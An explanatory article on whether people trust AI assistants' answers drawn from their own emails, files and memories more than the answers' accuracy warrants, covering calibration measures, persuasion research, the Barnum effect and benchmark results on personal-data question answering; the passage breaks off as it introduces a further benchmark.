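# Trust and accuracy in AI answers drawn from a user's own data

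## What it means for trust to exceed accuracy

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Siri can now answer questions using a person's own emails, files, photographs and past conversations, as well as general knowledge. Giving an AI system a user's own records to answer from is called own-data grounding. It allows answers that a general-purpose model could not otherwise give, and it may also change how readily people believe them. It is not yet clear whether belief rises more than accuracy does, and experiments so far have had mixed results.

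In this invented case, a user trusts an answer more than its accuracy warrants. In November 2026 a woman asks her assistant when her broadband contract ends. The assistant searches her email and calendar and finds the provider's confirmation of a 24-month contract, dated 3 March 2025, and a calendar entry for 3 March 2027 that reads "broadband renewal". It replies that the contract ends on 3 March 2027 and mentions the email. She recognizes the provider's name and the calendar entry she typed herself, and she arranges to cancel on that day. But in October 2025 she had accepted a faster connection, which restarted the 24 months, and the search missed the email about the upgrade. She will owe a fee for leaving seven months early, although every record the assistant used was genuine. If the assistant had told her only that broadband contracts often run for two years, she would probably have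 looked up her own.

### How assistants reach personal data

An assistant gets a user's personal data mainly from uploaded files, connected accounts such as Gmail, and memory, which consists of facts about the user that the assistant saves from conversations and reuses later. Connected accounts usually rely on retrieval, in which software searches stored records and gives the model the results to use when writing its answer.

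The large consumer assistants combine these routes. ChatGPT may draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps, though the list varies by plan and region, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. When memory is on, eligible information from a connected Gmail, Calendar or Drive account may also help personalize ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's guidance on Google apps. All users can have Claude search the same three Google services, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. Claude's memory is on by default on personal plans and updates during a chat. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, and the next conversation starts from the new date. Searching old chats is a separate function for paying users,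 described in Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

Google launched its version in January 2026 as an optional beta for paying subscribers in the United States. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) describes how the feature links Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search to the Gemini assistant. Microsoft lets Copilot users connect Outlook.com, OneDrive and Google accounts, and suggests questions such as when their next dentist appointment is. Apple (2026) began releasing Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, on 14 September. Apple's June announcement gave the example of finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email.

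Personalization means fitting a system's output to what is known about the individual user. Own-data grounding is one kind of personalization. Contextualization is another, and it changes only the framing. For example, an assistant might explain compound interest to a baker by comparing it to rising dough, but the interest works out the same for everyone. The content of the broadband answer, by contrast, depends on the woman's records, so an experiment on framing gives only indirect evidence about answers like hers.

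### Trust, reliance and perceived accuracy

Research on trust in machines long predates chatbots, and much of its vocabulary comes from work on autopilots and factory controllers. John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in automation* (2004) reviewed that work and defined trust as a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. This expectation is an attitude, which the paper distinguishes from reliance, a behavior. The woman in the example trusts her assistant, and she relies on it when she arranges the cancellation. Because the answer was wrong, her reliance counts as overreliance.

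Perceived accuracy is how likely a user thinks an answer is to be correct, which the user can state as a percentage. Trust is broader and includes judgments such as whether the assistant is discreet and well-meaning. A user may think it is both and still give a particular date only a 60% chance of being right, while another may dislike the product and believe nearly everything it produces.

Calibration is how closely people's beliefs about a system, or their reliance on it, match its accuracy. Lee and See called trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, which can lead to misuse. In one example from their review, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Trust that falls short can lead to disuse, where people reject help that would have served them.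 In another example from the review, operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

Two other ideas from the review, resolution and specificity, matter for personal data. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in a system's quality produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. A user with high functional specificity might trust an assistant to find an email but doubt its reading of a contract. A user with high temporal specificity would trust the contract answer less after changing email providers, when half the relevant messages are in another mailbox.

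Most studies measure trust by questionnaire and reliance by watching what people do, and the two often disagree. Lee and See explained this with a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect the choice. With an AI assistant, checking an answer often takes more effort than relying on it. Checking a date means searching through a mailbox, so a user with real doubts may accept the answer anyway. She would then report doubt on a questionnaire even though her behavior showed reliance.

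People who score higher on a trust questionnaire can catch more of a machine's failures than people who score lower. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, which Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. The scale measured a general disposition to trust automation, in advance, rather than trust in the particular machine, so the result does not show that trust makes people vigilant. It does show that a high questionnaire score is not reliable evidence that people will act on wrong answers.

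### A measure of excess trust

Excess trust is the change in perceived accuracy minus the change in actual accuracy when own-data grounding is added. Write P for perceived accuracy and A for actual accuracy, with 0 for the assistant without the user's data and 1 for the assistant with it:

excess trust = (P₁ − P₀) − (A₁ − A₀)

Suppose an assistant answers 70% of a set of questions correctly without users' personal data and 78% with it, while users' average belief that the answers are correct rises from 75% to 90%. Accuracy rises by 8 points and belief by 15, so excess trust is 7 points. Equivalently, users overestimate the assistant's accuracy by 5 points without the data and by 12 points with it, a difference of 7 points.

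The table sets that case beside three others. All the figures are invented.

| Case | Actual accuracy | Perceived accuracy | Excess trust | Final gap (belief minus accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief outruns accuracy | 70% → 78% | 75% → 90% | +7 | +12 |
| Accuracy outruns belief | 60% → 80% | 75% → 85% | −10 | +5 |
| Doubters catch up | 70% → 78% | 60% → 78% | +10 | 0 |
| Averages match throughout | 70% → 78% | 70% → 78% | 0 | 0 |

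In the second case, users believe the answers more, but accuracy rises by twice as much, so their overestimate shrinks from 15 points to 5. Excess trust is therefore negative even though users still believe too much. In the third case, excess trust is larger than in the first, yet users' belief ends up matching accuracy exactly because they began by underrating the assistant. Positive excess trust is a problem only when belief already matched or exceeded accuracy, or when it rises well past accuracy, so the starting gap needs to be reported with the result.

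The fourth case may not be as good as it looks. Suppose a user gets 100 answers based on her personal data, 78 of them correct, and puts the chance of being right at 78% for every one. Her average trust matches the accuracy, but she cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones. A second user gives about 95% to each correct answer and 18% to each wrong one, which also averages roughly 78%. If each acts on any answer she thinks is more likely right than wrong, the first acts on 22 errors and the second on none. Because their averages match, distinguishing these users requires a measure of discrimination, the ability to believe correct answers more than wrong ones.

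The formula also requires both quantities to be percentages for the same set of answers, which many experiments do not provide. A trust score on a seven-point scale cannot replace P. If trust scores rise while accuracy is held fixed, the result suggests the direction of excess trust but not its size. The baseline is also missing for some questions. Without access to the woman's email, an assistant could not give her a date for her broadband contract, so she would have no answer to believe. The comparison works best for questions that an assistant can attempt with or without the user's data, such as how much exercise a person should take or which laptop would suit them.

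### How researchers have measured belief against accuracy

The most complete demonstration of how to measure people's belief in a language model's answers doesn't use personal data. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to judge answers from three models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

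The researchers also extracted a confidence figure from each model. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, so the probability it gives to "C" over "A", "B" and "D" indicates how strongly it favors that option. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and took the probability of "true". Users of ordinary products never see these numbers. The researchers could then compare people's probabilities and the model's probabilities for the same answers with the answer key.

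For calibration they used a standard statistic, expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the distances, with fuller bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. If people give 90% to a group of answers of which 60% are correct, the distance for that bin is 0.30. Overbelief and underbelief both raise the statistic because it ignores the sign of the difference, whereas excess trust keeps the sign. Human error was well above the models' own, mainly because people rated too many answers to the multiple-choice questions as near-certain. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, the error was about 0.29 whether or not participants rated themselves expert in the topic.

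People were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60 across the three models, while the models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' confidence therefore contained some information about which answers were correct that the wording of their explanations did not convey to readers.

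A second set of experiments tested excess trust more directly. The researchers kept each answer fixed and varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. People responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". They also believed longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Because the answers were unchanged, their accuracy stayed the same, so the whole rise in belief was excess trust. An answer that cites two emails and a calendar entry is usually longer than one that cites nothing, so researchers who test own-data grounding without accounting for length could mistake the effect of length for an effect of personal data.

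The same study shows that people can become better at judging a model's answers without choosing better answers themselves. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions, and in 82% of cases they chose the model's answer. When the researchers selected explanations whose tone matched the model's confidence, participants' beliefs about its accuracy were better calibrated, and they were better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Their own choices were no more accurate; they could see which answers were doubtful but had no better alternative.

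These numbers may not fully apply to current assistants. The three models are old, and Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the range of model confidence, which left accuracy between 50% and 63%. People who expect the accuracy they see in everyday use will look overconfident on questions that hard. The participants also had little means of checking answers to physics exam questions or trivia. A person asking about her own contract can open the email, and may remember the upgrade anyway. Users of personal assistants could therefore be better judges than the people in the study, if they draw on their records and memory.

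### Recorded facts and inferences

How much the advantage is worth depends on what kind of statement the assistant makes. A recorded fact appears in the user's data, such as the 24-month term given in the provider's email. An inference is a conclusion the system draws from the data, such as "your contract ends on 3 March 2027." To reach that date, the system had to add dates and assume that nothing had later changed the terms. The addition was correct, but the terms had changed. Either kind of statement can be wrong, since the record itself may be wrong or out of date. The user can check a recorded fact by opening the record, but for an inference the record confirms only the starting point.

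Woodward's account of using Gemini at a tire shop includes both a fact read from his data and a guess based on it. When he asked for his license plate number, Gemini read it from a photo. It also suggested all-weather tires, citing family road trips it had found in his photos. The plate number is either right or wrong, and he could check it by looking at the photo. The tire suggestion depends on a guess about how the family will drive in the future. Woodward also described how such guesses can fail. Hundreds of photos taken at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that a man loves golf when he goes there because he loves his son, and checking the photos would not reveal the mistake.

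Memory makes it harder to tell recorded facts from inferences, because an assistant can store a conclusion and later retrieve it as if it were a record. OpenAI describes saved memories as details that users ask ChatGPT to remember or that ChatGPT itself saves as useful context. "Likes golf" could be saved either way. It is a recorded fact if the user said so and an inference if the system worked it out, however long it has been stored.

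Averaging over recorded facts and inferences can hide a large error in how much a user trusts one of them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80 of 100 answers report recorded facts and are right 95% of the time, while the other 20 are inferences and are right half the time. Overall accuracy is 86%. A user who gives every answer a 90% chance of being right overestimates the assistant by only 4 points on average, but she underestimates the recorded facts by 5 points and overestimates the inferences by 40.

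## Why personal data might raise or lower trust

Several psychological theories make conflicting predictions about whether people might believe an AI answer more or less when it draws on their own data. The usual expectation is that trust will rise. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), a paper on the use of language models for emotional support, predicts that people will trust a system more if it remembers them and adapts to them. It cites earlier findings that personalization increased trust in AI health advice and in recommendation software. However, people can trust a system more in this broad sense without thinking its answers are more accurate.

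### Relevance and familiarity

Researchers who study personalized messages often start from the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) describes two routes by which a message can change someone's attitude. On the central route, people think carefully about the arguments, a process called elaboration. On the peripheral route, they rely on a simple cue, such as the speaker's expertise. Which route they take depends on their motivation and ability to think the message through. Personal relevance increases motivation, and prior knowledge increases ability. Attitudes formed on the central route last longer, predict behavior better and hold up better against later counterarguments.

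Personal material can work on both routes at once. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) makes this argument about contextualization, which means framing a message in the reader's own terms. The message then feels familiar, which the reader may take as a sign that the source is trustworthy. It also feels relevant, which gives her a reason to think harder about it. When an answer is grounded in the user's own data, the personal material can also be evidence. In the broadband example, the provider's email was familiar and was also a reason to believe the date.

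If people treat familiarity as a cue to trust an answer, drawing answers from their own data should raise their belief in both good and bad answers. If personal relevance makes them think harder, they should believe good answers more and bad answers less.

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) supports the prediction about relevance. In the experiment, 145 students at the University of Missouri heard a recorded proposal that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Half learned that the change might come the following year, and half that it would come in ten years, too late to affect them. The recording contained either eight strong arguments, with statistics, or eight weak ones, such as the story of a friend who took a similar exam and now had a prestigious job. The students believed that the proposal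 came either from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or from a high school class.

When the exam might affect them, students who heard strong arguments viewed it about 1.1 standard deviations more favorably than students who heard weak ones. The expert source added only about 0.1. When the change was ten years away, strong arguments added about 0.3 and the expert source about 0.7. *Self-Schema Matching and Attitude Change* (Wheeler, Petty and Bizer, 2005) found a similar pattern by changing the message instead of the stakes. Matching a message to the reader's level of extroversion made argument quality matter more, so matching could increase or decrease persuasion.

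These results suggest that personal relevance could protect people from bad answers, but they have limits. A woman who asks when her contract ends already has a reason to think about the answer, whether or not the assistant can read her email, so any change in her scrutiny has to come from the personal material in the reply. Scrutiny also exposes only the faults that a reader can see. The email confirming a 24-month term was a strong argument, and the problem was a second email that the assistant never found. Thinking harder about the first email might have made her more confident, and on Petty and Cacioppo's account that confidence would have been harder to shift later. Both experiments also measured attitudes, which are judgments of how good something is, rather than how likely people thought a factual answer was to be correct.

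### Vague statements that seem personal

People tend to accept vague, general statements as accurate descriptions of themselves. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who aimed to have a little something for everybody. It is also called the Forer effect, after the psychologist who first tested it.

For *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Forer gave 39 students in his introductory psychology class a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with his or her name on it. Every sketch had the same 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5. The average rating was 4.26, and 34 of the 39 students gave a 4 or 5. On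 average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true.

Forer also asked how effective the questionnaire was at revealing personality, and 38 of the 39 students gave it a 4 or a 5. These ratings were not significantly related to the number of statements a student had accepted. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, yet gave the questionnaire a 4. Forer concluded that students needed to agree with only a little of the sketch to accept all of it, and that they then accepted the questionnaire too. He also thought that people judge a description better one statement at a time than as a whole.

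Many Barnum statements do fit the people who accept them. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, reviewed the research and objected to the view that participants were simply gullible. Thirty-eight of Forer's students said that they tended to be critical of themselves, and they were probably right. Their mistake was to treat this as evidence that the questionnaire worked. An assistant connected to a calendar might similarly tell a user that she gets tired in busy weeks. She may be right to agree, but the assistant could have written that sentence without the calendar, so her agreement is no reason to trust its next inference.

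Telling people that a description is about them makes them rate it as more accurate. In a 1972 experiment by Snyder and Larson, which Dickson and Kelly discuss, participants rated a general description higher when told it was specifically for them than when told it was true of people in general. Several later experiments found the same, although two found no significant difference. In a 1974 experiment described in SciTechDaily's *The Barnum Effect* (2022), Snyder varied how much personal data people supplied before student "astrologers" gave them all the same horoscope. People who gave no birth information rated its accuracy at 3.24 on average, compared with 3.76 for those who gave their birth month and 4.38 for those who gave the full date. Supplying data therefore raised the horoscope's perceived accuracy but not its actual accuracy. The comparison with an AI connected to a user's mailbox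 is loose, because an email about a contract can help the AI find the contract's end date, while a birth date doesn't help anyone describe a personality.

The effect should be strongest for vague inferences about character or mood. French, Fowler and colleagues (1991), in *Belief in Astrology*, gave 52 people, most of them students at a sixth-form college, three horoscopes each. One was a version of Forer's sketch, one came from a program that used the person's own birth date, and one was another person's. On average, participants rated Forer's sketch 3.69 out of 5 for accuracy, their own horoscope 3.08 and the other person's 3.06. Twenty participants thought the sketch was evidence for astrology, and 11 thought their own horoscope was. The broadband date, by contrast, is specific and could not apply to everyone. Dickson and Kelly noted that people often have no trouble recognizing false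 feedback when it is specific.

### Belief that machines are objective

People may also trust conclusions from their data because a machine drew them. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, an MIT thesis on belief in AI predictions, argues that the science behind AI encourages people to see it as rational and objective. They may then intuitively accept its answers without examining them. On this account, people should believe an answer more when they think it came from a machine than from a person. Flattery could also raise trust, since Lee found that people rated fictitious predictions as more valid when they were favorable than when they were unfavorable.

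Older experiments on personality readings give the idea little support. Dickson and Kelly concluded that it made no difference whether people received computer-scored or handwritten results. In one experiment they reviewed, readings supposedly analyzed by a computer averaged 3.48, the same as those supposedly analyzed by a psychologist. In another, Baillargeon and Danis expected the computer's higher status to make people more willing to accept unfavorable readings, and found no evidence that it did. But the computers in these experiments produced printouts and could not hold a conversation or quote someone's email, so people may see a current assistant quite differently.

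A belief in machine objectivity can explain excess trust only if that belief grows when personal data is added. Both answers being compared come from an AI system, so a constant belief in its objectivity would raise perceived accuracy equally with and without the data. The belief might grow if people see some records as measurements. A user who trusts her watch to count heartbeats could extend that trust to an assistant's conclusion that she is under stress, even though the watch measured only her pulse.

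### Correct details beside an uncertain inference

Correct personal details may make a nearby inference seem more reliable than it is. Dickson and Kelly suggested that one or two strikingly accurate statements might lead people to accept the rest of a reading. French and colleagues likewise wrote that people are impressed by specific details that fit and pay less attention to those that don't. The broadband answer put correct details beside a wrong end date.

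Bayes' rule gives the amount by which such details should change a reader's belief. Suppose that an assistant's inferences are right 60% of the time. Correct details appear in 95% of answers whose inference is right and in 90% of those whose inference is wrong. These figures are invented for illustration, and real rates would vary with the assistant and the question. The probability that an inference is right, given that correct details appear beside it, is:

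P(right | details) = (0.95 × 0.60) / (0.95 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.57 / 0.93 ≈ 0.61

Out of 1,000 answers, 600 contain a right inference, and 570 of those show correct details. The other 400 contain a wrong inference, and 360 of those also show correct details. The inference is therefore right in 570 of the 930 answers with correct details, so seeing correct details should raise a reader's belief that the inference is right from 60% to about 61%.

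If she treats the details as three times as likely when the inference is right as when it is wrong, her odds triple from 1.5 to 1 (60%) to 4.5 to 1 (about 82%). Her belief is then about 20 points too high, even though every detail she relied on was correct.

She might make this mistake by judging the assistant as she would judge a stranger. A stranger who named her broadband provider and the length of her contract would seem to have real knowledge, because a guess would usually be wrong. An assistant with access to her mailbox can copy both facts into its answer whether or not its conclusion is sound. More details of the same kind help only a little. Five independent details would bring the probability to 66%, but details copied from a single email are not independent.

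An answer without correct details should change her belief much more. With the same figures, correct details are missing from 5% of answers with a right inference and 10% of those with a wrong one, so their absence lowers the probability that the inference is right from 60% to 43%.

Correct details deserve more weight when the assistant would probably have got them wrong if its inference were wrong. For example, if two people in a household have separate broadband contracts and the assistant's most common error is to read the wrong one, the right account number would rule out that error. If correct details appeared beside only about 32% of wrong inferences, 82% confidence in the inference would be justified. The account number would not help the user detect the missed upgrade, because the upgrade changed only the end date and not the account number.

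### Reasons for trust to fall

Privacy concerns can lower trust even in an accurate assistant. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), a study of assistants that retrieve saved information about their users, valued the more personal and efficient answers. They also worried about leaks, and some doubted that deleting a memory really removed it. A correct detail could increase such worries by reminding the user how much the assistant can see. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured a decline in trust, which was smaller when the system handed control back to users after detecting a possible leak. Privacy concerns would be expected to lower scores on a trust questionnaire, but not necessarily people's confidence that a specific answer, such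 as a contract date, is right.

Privacy concerns may also affect actual accuracy. Some participants in the memory study protected their privacy by choosing which kinds of information to disclose. If a user connects her calendar but not her email, the assistant has fewer records to work from and may miss the one that contains the answer.

People may also suspect that an assistant is using what it knows to persuade them. According to Petty and Cacioppo, a warning of persuasive intent can change how closely people examine a message. *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion* (Teeny, Siev and colleagues, 2021) describes cases in which matching a message to its recipient backfired. Suspicion should depend on what the assistant does with the data. A user has little reason to suspect a motive when the assistant looks up her license plate number,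 but more reason when it cites her family photos while recommending tires.

A bad match may lower trust more than a good match raises it. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, showed political appeals to 1,101 American adults. Appeals to values that conflicted with a participant's politics reduced persuasion by more than appeals to shared values increased it. They suggest that a conflicting message can lead people to argue against it and think less of its source. If the same holds for AI assistants, an assistant that guesses well and badly equally often could lose trust overall. But the losses in this experiment came from conflicts with people's values. The researchers expect milder mismatches to have little effect either way, and wrongly assuming that a man loves golf would usually be a mismatch of this kind.

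Users also have reason to doubt an assistant when they know enough about their own lives to spot its mistakes. Petty and colleagues suggested that people may be better at judging claims about themselves because they have already thought about the subject and know more about it. Their experiment couldn't test this, since students in both groups knew equally little about the exam proposal. When an assistant answers from a user's own data, she may notice at once that it has her employer or her daughter's age wrong.

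This knowledge is better for some kinds of statement than others. In an experiment that Dickson and Kelly describe, Greene, Harris and Macon gave second-year students their real test results alongside reversed versions. The students could pick out the real ones, but they recognized their intellectual strengths and weaknesses more reliably than their personal characteristics. Users should likewise catch more errors in recorded facts than in inferences about their habits or temperament. They may also miss errors about facts they have forgotten, which are often what people ask an assistant to find.

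### Where the predictions differ

Many of these mechanisms would change trust when an assistant gains access to personal data, so comparing trust before and after cannot show which of them caused a change. The table lists experiments in which the mechanisms would produce different results.

| Change made in the experiment | One prediction | A competing prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Add a "based on your data" label to a general answer | Barnum effect: perceived accuracy rises | Credit from correct details: no change, because the answer contains none |
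| Add personal material to both well-supported and poorly supported answers | Familiarity: belief in both rises | Relevance: belief in the well-supported answer rises and belief in the other falls |
| Add a correct detail that has no bearing on the inference | Credit from correct details: belief in the inference rises | Bayes' rule: belief should not change |
| Attribute the same answer to a person instead of a machine | Machine objectivity: belief falls | Barnum effect: no change |
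| Give users more control over their data, with the answers unchanged | Privacy concern: trust rises | User's own knowledge: no change |
| Use the same data for a product recommendation instead of a lookup | Suspicion of persuasion: trust falls | Privacy concern: no change, because the access is the same |
| Insert an error into a recorded fact instead of an inference | User's own knowledge: belief falls sharply | Familiarity: belief stays high, because the answer still looks personal |

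If correct details make people believe an inference more while privacy concerns make them like the assistant less, a questionnaire that combines belief and liking into one score may show no change because the effects cancel out. Researchers can separate the effects by asking people how likely each statement is to be correct and, in different questions, how much they trust the assistant. The Barnum effect and familiarity can affect how a person judges the first answer she reads, but her own knowledge lowers her trust only after she notices a mistake, which may not happen in a single session.

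## Tests of whether personal data makes answers more correct

Excess trust depends on how much personal data changes the accuracy of answers, as well as how much it changes people's belief in them. In tests of language models, personal data helps most on questions about the user's own life, which a model could otherwise only guess at. Models are less reliable when they draw conclusions from the data, and the data can make their answers worse on questions unrelated to the user.

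### Four steps behind an answer

An answer drawn from personal data depends on four steps. A person or device makes a record, software finds it, the model reads it, and the model draws a conclusion from it.

The record itself may be wrong. A watch estimates sleep time from movement and pulse, but an assistant may report "6 hours 10 minutes" as a fact. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) describes a test built from five conflicting records of the same 30 days. The long-term profile may be out of date, the planner too optimistic and the person's own account biased. The activity log contains errors, and the device log has gaps. For each question, the system must choose an answer or skip it.

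The search may return an outdated record or miss a newer one, as it did with the broadband upgrade. The model may also misread a detail, such as mistaking an email's date for the contract's start date. Memory systems that store short extracts can lose such details before they reach the model. *MemOps* (2026), a test of how systems update their memories, reports that the memory system Mem0 retrieved the right conversation but often lost its fine details and the order of events. Finally, the conclusion may not follow from the record, as with the father's golf-course photos.

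Small error rates at each step add up. Suppose that the steps succeed 95%, 90%, 95% and 80% of the time, and that success at one step has no bearing on success at another. These rates are invented. The chance that all four steps succeed is:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.65

| Step | Example of an error | Success rate | Questions still on track, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the record | A sensor's estimate passes for a measurement | 95% | 950 |
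| Finding it | The search returns an outdated contract | 90% | 855 |
| Reading it | The model takes the email's date for the start date | 95% | 812 |
| Drawing a conclusion | Photos of a golf course become a love of golf | 80% | 650 |

About a third of the final answers are wrong, even though each step looks fairly reliable. Answers that only report a recorded fact skip the last step and are right 81% of the time. If a user opened the records and caught every misreading but no other errors, accuracy would rise only from 65% to 68%.

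Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A confusing question may cause both a bad search and a misreading, so the two errors spoil one answer instead of two. A model can also guess correctly after a step has failed. Both effects would push accuracy above 65%. The model may also notice that something is missing and decline to answer, which doesn't mislead the user.

*BioMem* (2026), a paper on memory for medical AI systems, tested a memory system called A-MEM on 325 medical questions that depended on long conversation histories. A-MEM answered 5% of questions correctly when it retrieved none of the memories it needed, 57% when it retrieved some, and 89% when it retrieved all of them. These three groups contained different questions, so part of the difference may arise because hard questions are also hard to search for. When A-MEM retrieved every memory it needed, it still got about one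 answer in nine wrong, and better searching could not have fixed those errors.

### Questions about the user's own life

When only the user's records contain the answer, a model without them has to guess or decline, so nearly every correct answer it gives with them is a gain. This is difficult to test without exposing real people's messages. *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 100 invented people whose backgrounds reflect the US population, with generated messages and calendar entries for each. These records imply facts without stating them. For example, pharmacy pickups and copayments may point to an illness that no message names. Some messages are decoys about somebody else. The researchers wrote 4,810 test questions and checked that the records contained enough evidence to answer them.

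The cheaper current models, which a company might use for a personal assistant, scored between 48% and 62%, and a stronger model scored 75.5%. The researchers also ran every question three times. The stronger model earned full credit in all three runs on 34.7% of questions, and the cheaper ones on fewer than 20%. If the stronger model had a 75.5% chance of full credit on every question in every run, it would have earned full credit in all three on about 43% of questions. The lower figure suggests that many of its answers earned only partial credit.

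The cheaper models did worst on three kinds of task: tracking how a situation had changed, inferring a broader pattern from someone's routines, and deciding whether to carry out a request that conflicted with the person's circumstances, such as when a user with diabetes asks the assistant to buy chocolate. On each kind, they got full credit in all three runs less than 6% of the time. The most common fault was omission. Of the answers about changing situations that fell short, 81% left out a fact about the current situation. The broadband answer was also incomplete, but because of a fault in the search. The cheaper models often found the relevant evidence and did not use all of it.

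Scores on a real mailbox could be lower, because Brown and colleagues made sure that at least two messages or entries supported each fact. A real person may discuss a change of plan by phone and leave no record.

Tests that draw on past conversations show a similar mix of gains and failures. LongMemEval, one of the most widely used, has 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. According to *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026), the questions test whether a system can extract information, combine information from different sessions, keep track of updates, reason about time, and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer.

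Giving a model more history does not always help it answer correctly. *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) reports that a model given the full history scored 50.6% on the shorter version of LongMemEval. The retrieval system HippoRAG 2 did better, at 57.6%, but another, RAPTOR, did worse, at 32.2%. On the longer version, the full-history approach gave the model 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and scored 12.2%, while the retrieval system SeCom selected fewer than 3,000 tokens and scored 42.8%.

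The best selection of data also varies by model. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026), a Mistral model answered 66.4% of LongMemEval questions when it saw only the recent part of the conversation and 19.2% when it saw everything. A GLM-4 model did better with the full conversation, answering 38.0% of questions compared with 16.0% when it saw only the recent part. Both are open models, and the larger models behind the main consumer assistants may cope better with long histories. Still, results this varied make it risky to assume that connecting another account will improve an assistant's answers.

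### Answering when the records fall short

A failed search does less harm if the assistant admits that it cannot answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how often models admit this. They called retrieved text sufficient if it contained enough information for a plausible, definite answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to name Ali's country, because he might live in Paris, Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

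The researchers labeled 115 difficult questions by hand, all about general knowledge rather than anyone's personal data. The retrieved text was insufficient for 52 of them.

| Model | Correct | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
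| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |

Each question is worth about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. But all five models gave a substantial number of wrong answers that they could have avoided by declining to answer. Even when the text was sufficient, they were wrong between 3.2% and 25.4% of the time.

Retrieval also made models decline to answer less often. On questions about recent facts, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every time without retrieved text and 18.6% of the time with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggested that having any text may make a model more confident. Much of the drop is reasonable, however, because the text was sufficient to answer 77.4% of these questions. Results on the 52 questions with insufficient text are better evidence of overconfidence.

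All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at recognizing when information is missing. Without changing the models, the researchers also combined each model's stated confidence with an automatic rating of whether the text was sufficient, and held back answers that seemed likely to be wrong. Among the answers still given, the share that were correct rose by 2% to 10%.

That check would probably not have caught the broadband error. The email confirming a 24-month contract supported a plausible, definite answer, so it counted as sufficient under this definition, which deliberately allows for text that supports a wrong answer. To hold back, the assistant would have needed a reason to suspect a later email existed, or would have had to ask the user whether anything had changed.

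### Claims about the user that go beyond the evidence

A model with accurate records may still attribute things to the user that the records don't support. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured this in *The Personalization Mirage* with MirageBench, a test released in August 2026. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, for example that one person was a software engineer, had gone rock climbing and owned a cat. The models then did six tasks for each person, including choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing the person's apartment.

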